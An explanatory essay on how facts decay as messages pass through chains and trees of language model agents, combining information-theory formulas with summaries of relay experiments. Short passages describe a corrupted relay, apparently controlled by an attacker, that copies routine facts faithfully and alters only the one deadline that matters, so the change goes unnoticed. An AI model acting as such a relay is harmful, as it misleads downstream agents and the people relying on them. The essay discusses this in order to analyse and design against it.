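# Can truth survive many hops through unreliable language model relays?

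## How a fact decays along a chain of relays

Many products built on large language models now divide a job among several agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading its instructions, using tools such as web search, and passing on its results as text. An agent late in the process often knows the original request only through what earlier agents wrote about it, like the last child in a game of telephone. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a product in which a lead agent directs several subagents, and it includes advice on minimizing the "game of telephone" among them.

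Before language models existed, researchers were already asking how much information survives such a chain. Geneticists studied the question for traits passed from ancestor to descendant, and physicists and communication theorists encountered the same mathematics, as Mossel recounts in *Survey: Information flow on trees*.

Suppose a contract requires a supplier to deliver a security report by Thursday 12 March 2026, with no extension. An intake agent reads the contract and writes a brief for a planner. The planner turns the brief into a task list for a writer, and the writer sends a cover note to a scheduler, which books the delivery. The contract is the source. The planner and the writer are relays, because each receives a message and passes on its own version of it. A hop is the passage of a message from one agent to the next, and the depth is the number of hops between the source and the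 receiver, which is three here.

At any hop, the date can be altered or lost. An alteration replaces it with a wrong date, as when the planner writes "19 March". A loss leaves it out, as when the planner writes a task list with no date. Fidelity is the share of the contract's facts that reach the scheduler correctly. For a single fact, it is the probability that the fact reaches the scheduler correctly.

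Real systems seldom form a single line. If the planner sends its task list to three writers, its fan-out is three. If the scheduler reads three cover notes about the same deadline before it writes anything, its fan-in is three. One of the agents may also be a corrupted relay, whose messages may be wrong in any way, including the most damaging. For example, an attacker who controls the writer would change the deadline.

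Alterations can be hard to spot because a message may keep the words while changing the fact. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a reviewer who finds that a vendor summary cannot go out before a deadline, because the security approval is missing. The next message still mentions the approval but calls it a formality to complete afterwards, and the agent that reads this message asks to send the summary. A search for the word "approval" would not reveal the change. Other handoffs they tested lost information when compression removed the name of whoever could grant the approval, or the safe fallback. Counting alterations or losses requires facts that can be checked with questions that have definite answers, such as whether approval must come before sending or whether the deadline is fixed.

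### The formula for a yes/no fact

Take the second of those questions. Suppose that each hop alters the answer with probability ε, turning "fixed" into "flexible" or the reverse. This ε is the per-hop error rate. Write F(n) for the probability that the answer is right after n hops. One hop later, the answer is right in two cases: it was right and the hop left it alone, or it was wrong and the hop happened to flip it back. So

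F(n+1) = (1−ε)·F(n) + ε·(1−F(n))

Subtract one half from both sides, and the right-hand side becomes (1−2ε)·(F(n) − ½). In other words, the margin over a coin toss shrinks by the factor 1−2ε at every hop. The margin starts at one half, because the source is right, and therefore

F(n) = (1 + (1−2ε)^n) / 2

*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) proves this formula for rumors passed by word of mouth. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) applies the same factor to messages between language model agents.

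At an error rate of 1%, the answer is right 91% of the time after 10 hops and 57% of the time after 100. At 5% it is right 67% of the time after 10 hops, and after 100 the receiver might as well toss a coin. A handy rule is that the margin halves about every 0.35/ε hops, which means every 34 hops or so at 1% and every seven at 5%. (Real rates depend heavily on the model: over six hops, the relays that Zeng (2026) tested in *Faithful, Not Corrective* kept at least 97% of the facts when the model was strong and between 61% and 82% when it was small.)

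The formula treats both directions of error as equally likely. That is doubtful for deadlines and approvals, since the handoffs that Sun and colleagues studied turned requirements into suggestions. Jackson and colleagues also give a version for unequal rates. Let a hop turn "fixed" into "flexible" with probability a, and "flexible" into "fixed" with probability b. A deadline that really is fixed then arrives as "fixed" with probability

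(b + a·(1−a−b)^n) / (a+b)

With invented rates of 2% for a and 0.5% for b, a fixed deadline arrives as "fixed" only 26% of the time after 100 hops, while a flexible deadline arrives as "flexible" 82% of the time. On much longer chains, about one message in five reads "fixed" whether or not the contract's deadline is fixed, so the message depends mostly on the relays' error rates. A receiver who saw only flexible deadlines would find most of them correct and think the chain was reliable.

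### Facts with many possible values

The date behaves differently from the yes/no question because there are hundreds of possible wrong dates. Once a hop alters "12 March", a later error will hardly ever restore it. Fidelity is therefore close to the probability that no hop altered the date, (1−ε)^n.

Mossel describes the exact model. Suppose a fact has q possible values and an error is equally likely to produce any of the wrong ones. One can then picture each hop as follows: with probability λ it copies the value, and otherwise it draws a fresh value at random from all q, which may by luck be the one it already had. An alteration rate of ε corresponds to λ = 1 − εq/(q−1). If no hop made a fresh draw, which has probability λ^n, the receiver holds the source's value. If any hop did, the receiver holds a random value, and that is right one time in q. So

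F(n) = λ^n + (1−λ^n)/q

With q = 2 this is the yes/no formula again, and with a large q it is very nearly (1−ε)^n. The results for three kinds of fact are:

| Error rate and hops | Yes/no | Day of the working week (q = 5) | Date in the year (q = 365) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10 hops | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| 1%, 100 hops | 57% | 43% | 37% |
| 5%, 10 hops | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 5%, 100 hops | 50% | 20% | under 1% |

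At a 1% error rate per hop, the kind of fact hardly matters over ten hops. Over a hundred, the date survives better than the yes/no fact, although it has the lowest accuracy of the three. The receiver is right about the date 37% of the time, which is more than a hundred times better than guessing, and right about the yes/no fact 57% of the time, which is only seven points better than guessing. λ^n, the chance that an unbroken series of copies connects the receiver to the source, is a better measure of survival. After these 100 hops it is about 37% for the date and 13% for the yes/no fact.

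Language model errors are probably not spread evenly across all wrong dates. A relay is more likely to change 12 March to 19 March than to 4 August. The more the errors concentrate on a few plausible alternatives, the more often one error will undo another, and a date that only ever flips between 12 and 19 March behaves like a yes/no fact.

Fidelity is also an average over facts, and some jobs need every fact to be right. At a 1% error rate per hop, a brief with twelve many-valued facts, the size Zeng used, arrives after ten hops with about eleven of them right. If the facts fail independently, all twelve arrive right only 30% of the time. When any single failure ruins the job, the success rates multiply. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) uses that product to estimate the reliability of agents that delegate tasks to one another.

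### When hops lose facts

Losses follow the same curve. If each hop drops the deadline with probability ℓ, the deadline survives n hops with probability (1−ℓ)^n. In Jackson and colleagues' model, a lost message stays lost because the next person has nothing to pass on.

A receiver can trust every symbol that arrives if the channel only erases symbols, but not if the channel can also flip them. *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (Ling and Scarlett, 2021) points out that relaying schemes for erasure-only channels appear to rely heavily on this certainty and do not seem to carry over to channels that flip symbols.

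If a yes/no fact passes through 100 hops and each has a 1% chance of losing it, the fact arrives 37% of the time. A receiver who tosses a coin when it doesn't arrive is right 68% of the time overall. If each hop instead has a 1% chance of altering the fact, the receiver is right 57% of the time. More importantly, a receiver knows when the fact has been lost and can ask for it, but cannot tell when it has been altered. A designer should therefore nearly always prefer a relay that leaves out a doubtful date to one that writes down its best guess.

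But the receiver must be able to see that something is missing. An empty field labelled "delivery deadline" makes the gap visible, whereas a fluent paragraph that never mentions a deadline looks complete, and the scheduler may conclude that the supplier can deliver at any time. A language model can also fill the empty field with something plausible, which turns a loss at one hop into an alteration at the next.

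A message can lose a fact even when it includes everything its author thought relevant. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine one agent that is told which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that is told which type the customer received. If each agent reports only its estimate of the probability that the two types match, both truthfully report 50%, and a third agent that reads the reports gets no information about whether they match. If they passed on the connector types instead, the third agent could determine the answer for certain. In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60.

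### Why a relay cannot add information

A cleverer relay further down the line generally cannot repair the damage, because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. The theorem concerns mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures in bits how much knowing B reduces one's uncertainty about A. A yes/no fact whose two answers are equally likely holds one bit.

Let U be the fact in the source, X the message that a relay receives and Y the message that it writes. If the relay has no other route to the fact, so that U affects Y only through X, then

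I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X)

The relay may shorten the message, rephrase it or reason about it at length, but its output cannot contain more information about the contract than the message it read.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a short argument for why this must be so. Even if the scheduler has the best possible method for working out the deadline from the writer's cover note, anyone who holds the planner's task list could produce a cover note the way the writer does, apply the scheduler's method to it, and be right exactly as often as the scheduler. So the best achievable result from the task list is at least as good as the best from the cover note.

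A stronger form of the data-processing inequality limits how much information a noisy hop can pass on. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys results showing that a hop that flips a yes/no fact with probability ε passes on at most (1−2ε)² of the information that reaches it. At a 1% flip rate, less than 2% of the original bit survives 100 hops. If each hop instead loses the fact 1% of the time and leaves a visible gap, 37% of the bit survives. The difference between alteration and loss is much larger in bits than the earlier figures of 57% and 68% would suggest.

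The theorem limits what an ideal reader could learn from a message, and real readers often learn less. Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and asked it to look up one of them. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when given eight times as much room to reason. More reasoning could help because the message contained the whole table. It would not have helped with the two reports of 50%. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, make the same distinction for a coordinator that works from other agents' reports. Suppose that two records name the same time slot, and that the reports leave ten equally likely candidates. A coordinator that may check two of them will name the right slot at most three times in ten, however long it reasons. Only a different report or another look at the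 records can raise that figure.

A relay can still be useful under these limits. If a long, cluttered message confuses its reader, a tidier version may lead to better answers even though it holds less information, and Tran and Kiela accept that teams of agents can catch up with a single agent when that agent makes poor use of a long context. (In their own tests, with equal budgets for reasoning, the single agent was the best system or statistically level with it at every budget except the smallest.)

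Knowledge from training complicates this a little. Suppose the brief reads "Thursday 13 March 2026". A relay can notice that 13 March is a Friday and flag the conflict, but so could the receiver, because the evidence was already in the message. If the relay also happens to know that this client's reports always fall due on the second Thursday of the month, it has information about the date that did not come from its predecessor, and the inequality no longer applies.

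### Four assumptions

The formulas above describe an idealized chain, and each of the following assumptions can fail when the relays are language models.

1. The error rate is constant. Differences between hops are easy to handle if one knows them: for a yes/no fact, the product of the factors 1−2ε for the separate hops replaces (1−2ε)^n. A single hop with an error rate of 50% makes that product zero, however good the others are. Differences between facts do more harm to a forecast. Suppose that 90% of yes/no facts never go wrong and the remaining 10% go wrong at one hop in ten. The average error rate is 1%, for which the formula predicts a fidelity of 57% after 100 hops. The true figure is 95%.

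2. Errors are independent of one another. Mossel and Ling and Scarlett both write this into the definition of the problem. Relays that run on the same model may well stumble over the same sentence, and errors that relays make together more often than chance would produce are correlated errors. One guarantee survives without independence. The chance that something goes wrong somewhere is never more than the sum of the chances at each hop, a bound that *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* recommends for planning. Ten hops at 1% therefore deliver the right fact at least 90% of the time. For a hundred hops the sum is 100%, and the guarantee is empty.

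3. The relays are honest. Deliberate distortion does not break the formula by itself, since Jackson and colleagues need only the average rate at which messages change and not the reason. But a corrupted relay need not keep to an average rate. It can copy a thousand routine facts perfectly and alter the one deadline that matters, and in a single line every message passes through it.

4. The relays have no source access, meaning that each one reads its predecessor's message and never the original record. Zeng imposed this rule in his experiment, and the data processing inequality depends on it. Liu and colleagues conclude that a chain which only passes messages along always weakens them, and that a longer chain helps only if the steps in between bring in new evidence. For the scheduler, that could be as simple as opening the contract.

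## What language models do to a message over many hops

The constant error rate is the easiest of these assumptions to test, because it predicts specific numbers. A chain that keeps 90% of its facts over ten hops should keep 81% over twenty and 35% over a hundred. Since 2025, several researchers have passed messages along chains of real language models, as in the telephone game, and counted the facts left at the end. Few of their chains follow the predicted curve. Some lose almost nothing, and others lose most of their facts early and then keep the rest.

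### Copying a brief for six hops

Zeng ran the experiment that comes closest to the idealized chain. A program wrote briefs from twelve invented facts each, such as who owns a ticket or how many days remain until a deadline. Each relay had to issue the complete brief again in one of five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and to copy names and numbers exactly ("precise prose" below)
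- JSON, a notation that stores data under named keys, with six fixed keys such as "people" and "constraints"
- lines of the form subject, predicate, object
- a flat list of keys and values, with a separate key for each fact

After each hop, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. Lost and altered facts therefore both count as failures.

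When the relay was a strong model (DeepSeek-v4-flash), the message hardly decayed. Precise prose kept every fact for six hops. The key–value list did worst, at 97.3%, and nearly all of its loss came at the first hop. Zeng also asked each relay to analyse which part of the brief was most urgent before passing it on. The messages grew by 24% to 53%, but fidelity changed by less than two points.

A small relay, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, did much worse, and the format mattered a great deal:

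| Format | Right after hop 1 | Points lost over hops 2–6 | Right after hop 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 96.2% | 14.5 | 81.7% |
| JSON with six fixed keys | 80.0% | 4.7 | 75.3% |
| Subject, predicate, object | 81.9% | 20.7 | 61.2% |
| Key–value list | 76.5% | 14.2 | 62.3% |

(Free prose lost 21.8 points over hops 2 to 6, the most of all.)

The first hop differs from the rest because it is the only one at which the relay converts the original prose into the new format. The small model is bad at this when the format is rigid. From the second hop on it only has to copy. In JSON, the first hop costs 20% of the facts and each later hop about 1.2% of those that remain. In precise prose the figures are 3.8% and 3.2%, which is close to a constant rate. A formula with two rates fits both:

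F(n) = (1−t)·(1−r)^(n−1)

Here t is the share of facts that the first encoding loses or alters, and r is the share that each later hop loses or alters. At these rates, JSON overtakes precise prose at about the tenth hop. Zeng puts the crossover at nine or ten hops and warns that this extrapolates beyond the six hops he measured.

Zeng argues that JSON drifts so little once the facts are in it because a closed set of keys gives every fact a fixed place. A relay that finds a deadline under "constraints" and has to fill in a field called "constraints" has few choices left. The key–value list lost about as much as JSON at the first hop but three times as much over later hops, so structure alone is evidently not enough. But Zeng tried only one fixed set of keys, and the small model may just have seen a lot of JSON in training. Zeng also suggests having a strong model write the JSON once and small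 models copy it. That should combine low loss at the first hop with slow drift, though he did not test it.

### A wrong name travels as well as a right one

Zeng then planted an error after the third hop by having a program replace one owner's name with a plausible name from outside the brief, so that "Felix Okafor" became "Hassan Petrov". The small relay carried both the altered and unaltered versions for three more hops. At the end, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of the altered chains, depending on the format, compared with 86% to 100% for the true name in the unaltered ones.

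The two ranges are so similar because the relay has no way to distinguish the right name from the wrong one. Nothing else in the brief implies who the owner is, so the relay just copies the name it receives. A format that resists drift therefore preserves the wrong name as well as the right one.

Zeng found that a planted error had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts, although the data for free prose do not rule out a loss of up to 13 points. He did not plant errors that contradict the rest of the message, such as "Thursday 13 March 2026", and those might not last as long.

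### A hundred hops of "the important parts"

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a much longer chain and a looser instruction. They started with an invented 195-word news article about the renovation of three public libraries and marked 26 elements in it, such as names, dates, sums of money, percentages, quotations and hedges. Every relay was Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, which received the previous message and was asked to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". They ran the 100-hop chain 100 times, and on average 8.8 of the 26 elements reached the end.

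Two-thirds of the elements were lost in the first 20 hops, and the number left hardly changed over the remaining 80. No constant loss rate fits this pattern. A loss of about 1.1% per hop would lead to the same endpoint, but it would leave 81% of the elements, or 21 of the 26, after 20 hops. The average loss over the first 20 hops was about 5.3% per hop, and at that rate only a tenth of one element would be left at the end.

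Part of the explanation is that some kinds of fact are lost much sooner than others. Hedges and the claims that people made in the article had a half-life of one hop, and percentages, quotations and durations had half-lives of one to three. People's names, dates and the council's vote had half-lives of 7 to 57 hops. The sum of money, the quantities and the names of the city and its council had half-lives of more than 100, and the city's name survived every run. This mixture of fragile and durable facts produces a steep fall followed by a plateau. The same kind of mixture made a single average rate inaccurate for the yes/no facts in the previous section.

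Sorting the facts by kind does not explain why the loss slowed along the chain. At least one of the three middling kinds was down to half after seven hops. At a constant rate, one in 20,000 of its facts would remain after a hundred hops, yet each of the three kinds kept at least a quarter. Perhaps the four dates in the article were not equally important to the story, and the relays dropped the less important ones first. Or perhaps the instruction does less harm as the message shrinks, because a relay can find more to treat as unimportant in the 195-word article than in the messages of about 50 words at the end of the chain. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

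In the terms used here, these are losses, not alterations, because the messages got shorter instead of filling up with other content. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked a last relay to write the message up for a human reader, the number of elements went from 8.7 to 8.8. The lost facts did not return, which is what we would expect from the data processing inequality.

The relays did change how certain the message sounded. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored their assertiveness on a ten-point scale. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hops they had all moved to about 4.4, and the gap between the extremes had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6. This resembles what happens to a yes/no fact on a long chain with unequal error rates. If the same happens to contracts, a binding deadline and a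 hoped-for one would sound about equally certain by the time they reached the scheduler.

A message can keep changing even when the number of surviving facts stays the same. In another experiment, the source described three points of view on data privacy. On average, fewer than one of the three remained after 100 hops, and most of that loss came early. But the wording of analytical frameworks and instructions, which was rare in the source, became steadily more common along the whole chain.

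### Translation there and back

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested relays on translation, a harder task than copying. Models with seven or eight billion parameters translated English texts into another language and back for 100 rounds. A separate model split the resulting English into single claims and checked each one against the original.

One text was about a lorry driver who was fined because his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus in the story had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. After a hundred rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, and there had been an explosion. Unlike the shrinking news article, this story stayed about the same length and looked complete throughout, so a later relay had no sign that anything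 was wrong.

The language made a big difference. On news articles, factual accuracy fell four to five times as steeply through Thai as through French. Chains that mixed languages and models did worst. When each round went through four foreign languages, about 5% of the claims were right after ten rounds, which is 50 hops, and 4% after 100 rounds. This chain levelled off too, but only once there was almost nothing left to lose. (Part of the harm from extra languages is simply depth, since a round through four languages has five hops and a round through one has two.)

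Factual accuracy in a translation chain can also level off while most of the facts are still intact. Mohamed and colleagues repeatedly translated 30 articles into French and back, varying the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly over the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it was still falling at the end.

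This is probably because a relay without randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so once a round returns a text unchanged, every later round will too. From then on, any errors in the text are permanent and no more facts are lost. Such a chain breaks the assumptions of independent errors and a constant error rate, because whether one round makes a mistake depends on whether the previous round did.

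### How much the instruction matters

Zeng's relays were instructed to keep everything, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara's had to select what to keep. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use language models, tests the effect of such instructions more directly. An earlier experiment had passed messages along a chain of 15 agents and told each of them to be "as accurate as possible", or words to that effect. The audit repeated the experiment with that request, without it, and with a request to be as inaccurate as possible. When the request for accuracy was simply left out, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster.

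The audit also found no statistically significant difference between leaving out the request and asking for inaccuracy (p = 0.079). This is weak evidence that the two are alike, because the estimated difference was four times as large as the one that counted as significant, but much noisier. The audit measured how similar whole messages were in meaning, and a message can score high on that even if its deadline changes.

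Still, the direction agrees with other results. Mohamed and colleagues found that translation prompts with tighter constraints preserved more facts. With Zeng's strong relay, one instruction to be precise made prose as faithful as JSON, with messages 26% shorter. Such an instruction is a very easy safeguard to add to a relay whose job is to copy.

### Stages that transform the facts

Many agents instead calculate, select or write an argument, and the next agent works from the result. Zeng cites an experiment by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. He suggests his own strong relay avoided such a collapse because it only had to restate the content. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) varied only the message between two stages of a pipeline, keeping the stages, the number of model calls and the budget the same. Some pipelines lost up to 40 points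 of accuracy at that handoff, and the content the message kept mattered more than its length.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed individual errors through a four-stage pipeline. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes ratios and changes from them, a writer turns these into a few hundred words of prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings. Right after the first stage, a program altered 346 figures, most of them by 15% to 40%.

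In Singh and Pawar's illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to disrupted supply chains, and the reviewer approves the analysis. By then the original mistake is hard to see. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Newer models may well do better, and the best one Singh and Pawar tried on the researcher's output caught 87%. But a figure that is wrong by 15% is often plausible, and then even a skilled auditor can't detect the error without the filing.

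In a second version of the pipeline, also without any checks, Singh and Pawar counted how many wrong figures remained in the text after each stage. The analyst dropped about 5% of them, the writer 29% of what was left, and the reviewer 8%. So the rate depends on what each stage does, and the writer, which has to fit everything into a short narrative, removes the most. But an error may survive even when the wrong figure is dropped. The writer may leave out the $71.2 billion and keep the 8.3%, and a search for the wrong figure would then find nothing.

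Singh and Pawar build a model from three escape rates. A number-matching program at each handoff missed 24.6% of the errors after the first stage, 48.3% after the second and 89.3% after the third. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 11% of the errors would slip past all three checks, but in the experiment 23% did. Multiplying them is valid only if the checks fail independently, but here an error that got past the first check nearly always got past the others.

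Later agents can also improve a text, provided they have more to go on than the previous message. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that answered questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and could use its training knowledge. In the chains of three, a score for unsupported claims (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because revision removed a few true claims along with the doubtful ones. These results do not conflict with the decay in chains of pure relays, because the agents were revising an answer to a question they could see.

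### Relays that learn along the way

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied a chain in which every agent gathers some evidence of its own. The study used 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each agent plays one round and then writes a note of at most 300 characters. The next agent sees only that note before playing a round of a slightly different version of the game. All of a game's rules can be stated within 300 characters, so the limit alone does not force an agent to leave any out.

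Each of the six models learned less as a chain of eight agents than as a single agent playing eight rounds with its full history. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain played about as well as the single agent did in its fourth round.

Liu also graded the notes rule by rule. For the two strongest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89% and 87% of the time, respectively. Agents repeated a wrong rule in the next note 60% and 49% of the time and corrected it 16% and 20% of the time. Errors therefore persisted less often than Zeng's planted names, presumably because each agent could check the note against its own game. A missing rule appeared in the next note about one time in seven.

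The share of rules recorded correctly in the notes rose to about 50% and stayed there. Liu's rates roughly explain this level. If each hop drops 11% of the correct rules and supplies 14% of the missing ones, the share levels off at 14/(14+11), or 56%. The same calculation gives 54% for the other model. Even after the curve flattens, the chain loses about one correct rule in nine at every hop and infers others to replace them.

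To find the source of the loss, Liu let the writer of each note read the complete record of all earlier rounds but kept the 300-character limit. In the ten games where each model lost the most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, so most of that loss came from summarizing summaries. Agents leave out observations that nobody understands yet, and the next agent then cannot combine them with what it sees in its own round.

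This also explains why instructions to the writer hardly helped here, though they helped a lot with copying. Telling a relay to keep what matters works only if the relay can recognize what matters. GPT-6.1 Sol's chains scored 1.65 out of 5 with the ordinary request, 1.98 when Liu asked the writer to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when he asked for a ledger of confirmed, excluded and open points. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for raw observations.

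### A bound on the spread, not on the damage

A theorem in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer a guarantee for long chains. It covers one agent that makes T tool calls in a row, where each query may depend on earlier responses. Each response gets a distortion score between 0 and 1 for how far it departs from the facts it should contain, and D(T) is the sum of these scores.

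The proof uses a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is always its current value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The best running forecast of D(T) is such a sequence. If no single response can move the forecast by more than a limited amount, then

P[ D(T) − E[D(T)] ≥ √(2T(1+γ)·ln(1/η)) ] ≤ η

for any η between 0 and 1, where E[D(T)] is the expected total and γ measures how strongly one response affects later ones. For example, η = 0.05 gives a margin that the total exceeds at most 5% of the time. The margin grows only with the square root of T.

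This limits how far the total can rise above its expected value, but not how high the expected value can be. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with models of seven to eight billion parameters, the total rose by about 0.5 per call, out of a possible 1. After ten calls, one model's total was 5.26 out of a possible 10, and the theoretical ceiling was 9.15. Fan and colleagues stress that the errors cannot grow exponentially, but this is already guaranteed because each call adds at most 1 to the total.

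The proof also assumes that each response's influence fades by a constant factor with every step, but the name Zeng planted did not fade. Fan and colleagues recommend going back to an authoritative source about every nine steps because, under this assumption, a factor of 0.7 per step brings the influence below 5% after nine. If relays copy an error faithfully, there is no particular reason to choose nine steps.

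### What decides the shape of the curve

One can split several of these chains into an early and a late part and work out the average share of facts that a hop loses or alters in each. The figures of Zeng, Ghafouri and Ferrara, and Mohamed and colleagues give these rates:

| Chain | Early hops | Later hops |
|---|---|---|
| Strong relay copies precise prose | 0% (hop 1) | 0% (hops 2–6) |
| Strong relay copies a key–value list | 2.7% (hop 1) | about 0% (hops 2–6) |
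| Small relay copies precise prose | 3.8% (hop 1) | 3.2% (hops 2–6) |
| Small relay copies JSON with fixed keys | 20% (hop 1) | 1.2% (hops 2–6) |
| Relay selects the important parts | 5.3% (hops 1–20) | about 0% (hops 21–100) |
| Small relays translate through four languages | 5.7% (hops 1–50) | under 0.1% (hops 51–500) |

Apart from the first row, where nothing changes, only the small relay that copies precise prose loses accuracy at close to a constant rate. For the others, a forecast from the early hops is far too pessimistic. A designer who measured only the first hop of the JSON chain would expect 26% of the facts to be right after six hops, but 75% were.

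The relay's task probably matters most. A strong model told to copy everything barely changes the message, whereas a capable model told to pick out the important parts soon drops two-thirds of it. The two experiments used different models and texts, so this comparison is not clean, but the *PIMMUR* replication changed only the instruction and found an effect in the same direction. A better test would have the same model do both tasks over a hundred hops.

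Model strength and format both matter when relays have to copy a message, and format matters more when the model is weak. After six hops, the gap between the best and worst formats was 2.3 points with Zeng's strong relay and 20.5 points with his small one. A designer who uses strong models throughout can mostly ignore format, but one who puts a small model anywhere in the chain should choose a format that suits it.

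A chain levels off when the message reaches a form that the relays return unchanged, or when new evidence replaces what they drop. These chains levelled off with 97%, 50%, 34% and 4% of the facts intact, so a designer who sees only that the messages have stopped changing cannot tell what share of the facts survived.

Stronger models will not necessarily solve the problem when relays have to work things out. In Liu's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in the chain (0.03 points out of five) on games it could solve within two rounds, but it lost 1.01 points on games that took it more than four rounds or that it never solved. The weaker models lost most on games that the strongest ones found easy. As models improve, the loss moves to harder tasks, which people will presumably give them.

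## Fan-out and what the copies jointly preserve

In all these chains, each relay had one reader. Suppose instead that the planner sends its task list to three writers, each writer briefs three assistants, and so on. After ten hops there are 59,049 copies of the deadline. How many of them the reader can see determines whether they preserve the deadline better than a single chain.

Mathematicians call this model broadcasting on a tree. An agent that holds one copy gains nothing from the others. Its copy travelled along one route of ten hops, unaffected by the other branches, so the formula for a chain still gives the probability that it is right. Mossel points out that far enough down the tree, a single copy is practically independent of the source. But a reader who collects all the copies can compare them, and together they may be enough to recover the original message even when each one alone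 is little better than a coin toss.

### When a vote over all the copies succeeds

Take a yes/no fact again, such as whether the deadline is fixed. Every relay sends its message to b others, and every hop alters the answer with probability ε, independently of the other hops. (If the intake agent alters the deadline before the message branches, all the copies inherit the error and no reader can undo it.)

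Each copy at depth n scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and S is the sum over all bⁿ copies. A majority vote gives the right answer when S is positive. With λ = 1−2ε, one copy has an average score of λⁿ, so the average of S is (bλ)ⁿ. S also varies from one run to the next, and the vote is useful only if the average is large compared with this variation.

To measure the variation, take the average of S², which is the sum over all pairs of copies of their average product. If two copies separated j hops before the end, there are 2j hops between them, and their average product is λ^(2j). Each copy has b^j − b^(j−1) such partners. Adding everything up and dividing gives

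(average of S)² / (average of S²) = (bλ²)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − 1/b)·Σ (bλ²)^j), with j running from 1 to n

Everything now depends on bλ². If it is below 1, the denominator stays bounded while the numerator shrinks towards zero, so in a deep tree the variation swamps the average. If it is above 1, the numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate and the ratio settles at a positive value, however deep the tree. The vote therefore keeps some information at any depth when

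b(1−2ε)² > 1, or equivalently ε < ½(1 − 1/√b)

This is the Kesten–Stigum threshold. The critical error rate is 14.6% for a fan-out of 2, 21.1% for 3 and 34.2% for 10.

For yes/no facts, no way of combining the copies can succeed above these error rates, even one cleverer than a vote. By the strong data-processing inequality, one copy at depth n holds at most (1−2ε)^(2n) of the original bit. Mossel describes a proof that all the copies together hold no more than the sum of these amounts, which is (b(1−2ε)²)ⁿ bits and shrinks to zero as n grows when b(1−2ε)² is below 1. This needs a proof because sources can sometimes hold more information together than the sum of what each holds alone, as in Chu and Shen's example, where two connector types that are worthless separately settle the answer when combined.

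Kesten and Stigum showed in 1966 that information survives on one side of the threshold, but the first proof that none survives on the other side did not appear until 1995, according to *Accuracy-Memory Tradeoffs and Phase Transitions in Belief Propagation* (Jain, Koehler and colleagues, 2019).

### How much survives

The ratio settles at R = (bλ² − 1)/(bλ² − λ²). Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on trees near criticality*, give an equivalent expression as a lower bound on the information that survives. It follows that an ideal reader of all the copies is right at least (1+R)/2 of the time at any depth:

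| Error rate | One copy after 20 hops | All copies, fan-out 2 | All copies, fan-out 3 | All copies, fan-out 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | at least 97.9% | at least 99.0% | at least 99.8% |
| 5% | 56% | at least 88.3% | at least 94.1% | at least 98.7% |
| 10% | 51% | at least 71.9% | at least 85.9% | at least 96.9% |
| 20% | 50% | falls to 50% | at least 55.6% | at least 90.1% |
| 30% | 50% | falls to 50% | falls to 50% | at least 70.8% |

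Accuracy also has a ceiling, because every copy descends from the source's first b messages. With a fan-out of 2, a reader of those two messages is right with probability 1−ε, and no reader further down can do better. At an error rate of 5%, the true accuracy therefore lies between 88.3% and 95%.

These guarantees are expensive. A tree with a fan-out of 2 has over a million copies after 20 hops, and someone has to pay for the model calls and gather the results. For language model agents, the table is more useful as a guide to shallow trees, where accuracy is at least as high as the figures shown.

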